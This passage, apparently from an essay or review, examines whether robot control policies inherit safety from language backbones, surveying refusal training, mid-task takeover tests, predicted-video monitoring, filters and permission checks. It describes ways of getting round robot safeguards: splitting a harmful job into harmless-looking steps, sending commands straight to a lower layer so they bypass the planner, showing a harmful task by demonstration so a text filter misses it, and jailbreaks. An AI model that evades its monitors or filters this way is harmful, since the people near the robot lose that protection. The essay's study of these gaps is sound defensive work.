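Even the three-point gap between 36% and 33% isn't good evidence of caution. In simulation, π0 reached the point of imminent harm in 61% of unsafe trials, and then often failed for ordinary reasons such as a poor grip. With refusal training, it got that far in 6%. On the real arm, a policy trained only on safe tasks handed a dangerous object to a baby mannequin in 82 of 100 trials, and the refusal-trained policy never did.

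These results suggest that the robots learned safety from the refusal examples rather than inheriting it. The policies treated safe and unsafe tasks almost alike until they were trained on those examples. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look and sound very similar, as one would expect if the network had learned to recognise particular scenes and phrases. If it had inherited a general ability to recognise what hurts people, similar wording should have caused fewer failures.

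Chen and colleagues suspect that robot training suppresses or bypasses safety knowledge that the backbone still has. They point out that a separate VLM, acting as a judge, recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their tests, though none of the threats to people's property. But that judge was Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, which is much larger and newer than the backbone inside π0. π0's backbone also probably never learned to refuse, so there may have been little to suppress.

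The language backbone may still have helped the policies learn refusals from so few examples. Researchers could check this by giving the same refusal demonstrations to three policies, built on a safety-trained VLM, a raw VLM and a video generator, then testing them on kinds of hazard absent from the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues' results don't settle this, because their refusal examples came from the same set of paired scenarios as the tests.

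A robot that refuses to start a task may still finish one that is already under way. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task and then handed control to a policy trained to avoid it. Several policies that wouldn't turn on a stove when they had control from the start did so in nearly every trial when they took over partway. Others stopped but dropped the bottle the robot was holding. Similarly, chat models sometimes continue a harmful answer if someone supplies its opening words.

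Liu and colleagues took recordings of the forbidden task and replaced every action with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it was. They trained the policy on these together with unchanged recordings of permitted tasks. After a takeover, it completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of trials, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and never dropped anything. With training in the style of *HazardArena*, where the arm returns to its resting position, the policy still completed the task in 11.6% of trials and sometimes dropped objects. Success on permitted tasks stayed at 97% and 93% in two sets of tests.

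This is good engineering, but it solves a narrower problem than refusal. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, each policy learned to avoid one task that the researchers had chosen in advance, so it didn't have to judge whether a request was harmful. All the tests used OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, on tasks where holding still is safe, as it wouldn't be if a pan of hot oil were tipping over.

### If another kind of policy takes over

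A WAM like DreamZero would inherit almost no alignment. Its text encoder doesn't write answers, so nobody has trained it to refuse. But the encoder is frozen, so robot training can't erode what it represents. Karne and Balaji's probes could separate harmful from harmless instructions in raw language models with no apparent refusal training, so a similar monitor might work on DreamZero's encoder. That monitor would be an added safeguard rather than inherited alignment, and it could turn out to depend mostly on vocabulary.

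Cosmos 3 is more promising, because half of it reads and writes text. Before each task, a developer could ask that half whether the robot should go ahead, as *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* did with a language model. The quality of its answers would depend on its safety training and on whether developers leave that half intact when they adapt the model to a robot.

WAMs have had few safety tests so far. The broadest, *RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu et al., 2026), edited real images of robots to add hazards such as a blade near a hand or an overfull sink, then gave 13 policies these images with matching instructions. DreamZero, Cosmos Policy, LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM produced unsafe actions 100% of the time, as did π0 and π0.5. OpenVLA did slightly better, at 95.67%.

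These figures sound worse than they are. Yin and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if any part of the predicted movement exceeded a tiny threshold, so a robot that pulled away from the person would also fail. No robot moved during the test. The results show that neither VLAs nor WAMs stand still when they should, but they can't show which is more dangerous.

Yin and colleagues then trained one policy, WoG, to stay still in hazardous scenes. WoG combines a VLM with predicted features of the future. Its unsafe rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%, but its success on one set of ordinary tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1%. Part of the safety improvement may have come from WoG learning to stop when a picture looked edited, because the safe training examples were real recordings and the unsafe ones started from edited images. A fairer version of the experiment would include harmless edited scenes.

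V-JEPA 2-AC works from a goal image instead of an instruction, so whoever supplies the image decides what the robot tries to do. When the system searches for actions, engineers could penalize those whose predicted outcomes look dangerous, such as a blade close to a hand. The penalty would work only as well as the predictions, and *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) found that an action that scores better in the model than the recorded one can leave the real robot further from its goal.

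The safety of a simulation-trained controller depends on its reward. The usual penalties for collisions and excessive torque protect the robot, and engineers could add others that protect people nearby. But a controller that receives only a target speed and direction has no information about why someone wants the robot to move, so it can't refuse a harmful errand.

Purpose-built networks learn what their demonstrations contain. People doing ordinary jobs rarely record themselves hurting anyone, but *HazardArena* shows that this helps little, since π0 did unsafe tasks after learning only from safe ones. Generalist's GEN-1.5 can copy a task from a single demonstration, so a person could show it something harmful without putting the request into words, and a text filter would miss it.

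All these policies could work under a language model that plans the task and can refuse it, as in the layered robots that many companies are building. Much of the hope for inherited alignment would therefore remain even if VLAs were no longer dominant. Inherited alignment may even become more likely, because a planner that only writes text needs no training on motor commands and so can keep its safety training.

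However, the layers also create a gap. A planner may break a harmful job into steps that each look harmless, such as "open the drawer" and "pick up the knife", and the policy below would carry them out with no information about their purpose. Anyone who can send commands straight to the lower layer bypasses the planner. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), points out that a language model also brings its weaknesses, including vulnerability to the well-known methods of getting past chat models' refusals.

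### Checking the predicted video

The chance to inspect a predicted video before the robot moves may be the one safety advantage that WAMs have over VLAs.

Google has shown that predicted video can expose dangerous behaviour. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace and had the video generator Veo predict what a policy would do. In one video, the robot was told to close a laptop with scissors in the way, and it closed the laptop on them. When the team set up such scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the unsafe ways the videos had predicted. The policies were Gemini-based VLAs and Veo was a separate simulator, so developers can test a VLA this way before release without switching to a video backbone.

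A WAM's own prediction would be more useful while the robot is working, provided it matches what the robot then does. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured the match with

$$c = \exp\bigl(-\alpha\, d(o, \hat o)\bigr),$$

where $\hat o$ is the predicted image in compressed form, $o$ is the real one after the robot has moved, $d$ is the average squared difference between them, and $\alpha$ is a constant, usually 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 1. Using only this score, a simple classifier ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one 77% of the time for Cosmos Policy and 88% for LingBot-VA.

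Those percentages leave out the tasks on which failed attempts scored higher than successful ones. This happens when a robot gets stuck and the model predicts, accurately but uselessly, that nothing will move. The score also measures whether a prediction is right, not whether the action is safe, so a robot that predicts and then carries out a harmful task perfectly would score very well.

An engineer checking a plan in advance can't compare it with the real outcome. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) instead uses a separate network to infer the robot's movements from the predicted video, and compares them with the actions the policy is about to take. If they differ, the video is a poor guide to what the robot will do. If they agree, the video could still be wrong about how the world will respond. For example, the robot might reach for a glass exactly as the video shows, but the glass might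 slip.

Most WAMs stop using a prediction once they have produced the actions, according to *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026). One exception, FFDC, keeps the prediction and compares it with new camera images as the robot moves. When the two diverge, it cuts the remaining actions short or makes a new plan. That could limit the damage from an accident, but it wouldn't prevent harm from a plan that unfolds as predicted.

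The need for speed makes all of this harder. At its fastest, DreamZero makes new predictions far too often for a person to review, and its video may be too rough to judge. Fast-WAM and JAM offer no video to check. A developer could slow down and generate a clear video only before risky steps, but something would first have to recognise which steps are risky.

Video also can't show a person's reasons. In Karne and Balaji's example, cream cheese going into a bowl looks the same whether or not someone wants to make a dog sick. DreamZero's predictions cover only 1.6 seconds, so a video may show the robot turning on a stove but end long before the fire starts. Predicted video is best suited to catching immediate physical accidents, such as a blade swinging towards a hand, which are also the cases where a text filter is least useful.

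Without a video, engineers could monitor the network's internal features, but that may not work on every WAM. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple linear test on these features clearly detected a moved camera or a noisy image in Cosmos Policy, but hardly at all in LingBot-VA. Harmful requests might be easier or harder to detect than these disturbances.

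### Can developers add the same safety to any robot?

One natural reply to the inherited-alignment argument is that safety doesn't have to come from the backbone, because a developer can put a language model in front of any policy to reject harmful instructions. Google's Veo study makes this point about plainly unsafe instructions, such as pouring bleach over electronics. A filter can reject these without any information about which policy would carry them out. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) develops the idea with written rules for the language models that direct robots and automatic ways to amend rules that work badly.

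If this works well, the future of VLAs matters much less for safety than the inherited-alignment argument implies. A WAM with a good filter would be safer than a VLA without one. The evidence so far supports part of the reply. Asking GPT-6 Astra-style agents a single question before they move takes little compute. Refusal training worked on the hybrid WoG and on π0, which probably had no refusals to inherit.

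But existing filters have large gaps. The ones Karne and Balaji tested caught blunt statements of harm well but missed most of the implied ones, although people usually recognised the intent. Developers built those filters for chat, where people tend to spell out what they want. With robots, the harm often depends on who is in the room or what happens next, so *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for several layers of protection that take the situation into account.

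Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, doubt that training a model to refuse can ever make its actions safe. They write about software agents that delete files and move money. Harmful text is harmful whoever asks for it, they argue, but whether deleting an account is harmful depends on whether the user had permitted it, and the model may have no way of finding out. They would have a separate program allow an action only if the authority it requires falls within what the user has granted:

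$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A .$$

Here $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user has given. For a household robot, $A$ might include the sink and the dishwasher but exclude the stove and the knife drawer. The check would work the same way for a VLA, a WAM or a network with no language, and nobody could get around its rules by persuasion.

Li and Zhao's claim that training can't make actions safe is too strong for robots, since refusal training in *HazardArena* cut π0's unsafe completions on a real arm from 39.6% to 0.4%. In those tests, the camera image and the instruction contained most of what the policy needed to recognise the danger. Li and Zhao are more convincing about dangers that depend on information missing from both, such as whether a bottle of pills belongs to the person asking for it. Their solution is harder to apply in a kitchen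 than on a computer. Deleting an account is a single, clearly defined command, but a robot's movements are a stream of numbers from which a program would have to work out that the robot is about to use a knife. Strict limits could also rule out much of what people want a robot for, including cooking.

Unlike inherited safety, added safety depends on someone choosing to install it. A company that sells household robots has strong reasons to install a filter and limit what the robot may touch. A hobbyist who downloads a WAM may not bother. A language backbone would protect people from that hobbyist's robot only if its refusals extended to movement. π0.5, which anyone can already download, has a language backbone, yet it completed harmful requests about as often as harmless ones.
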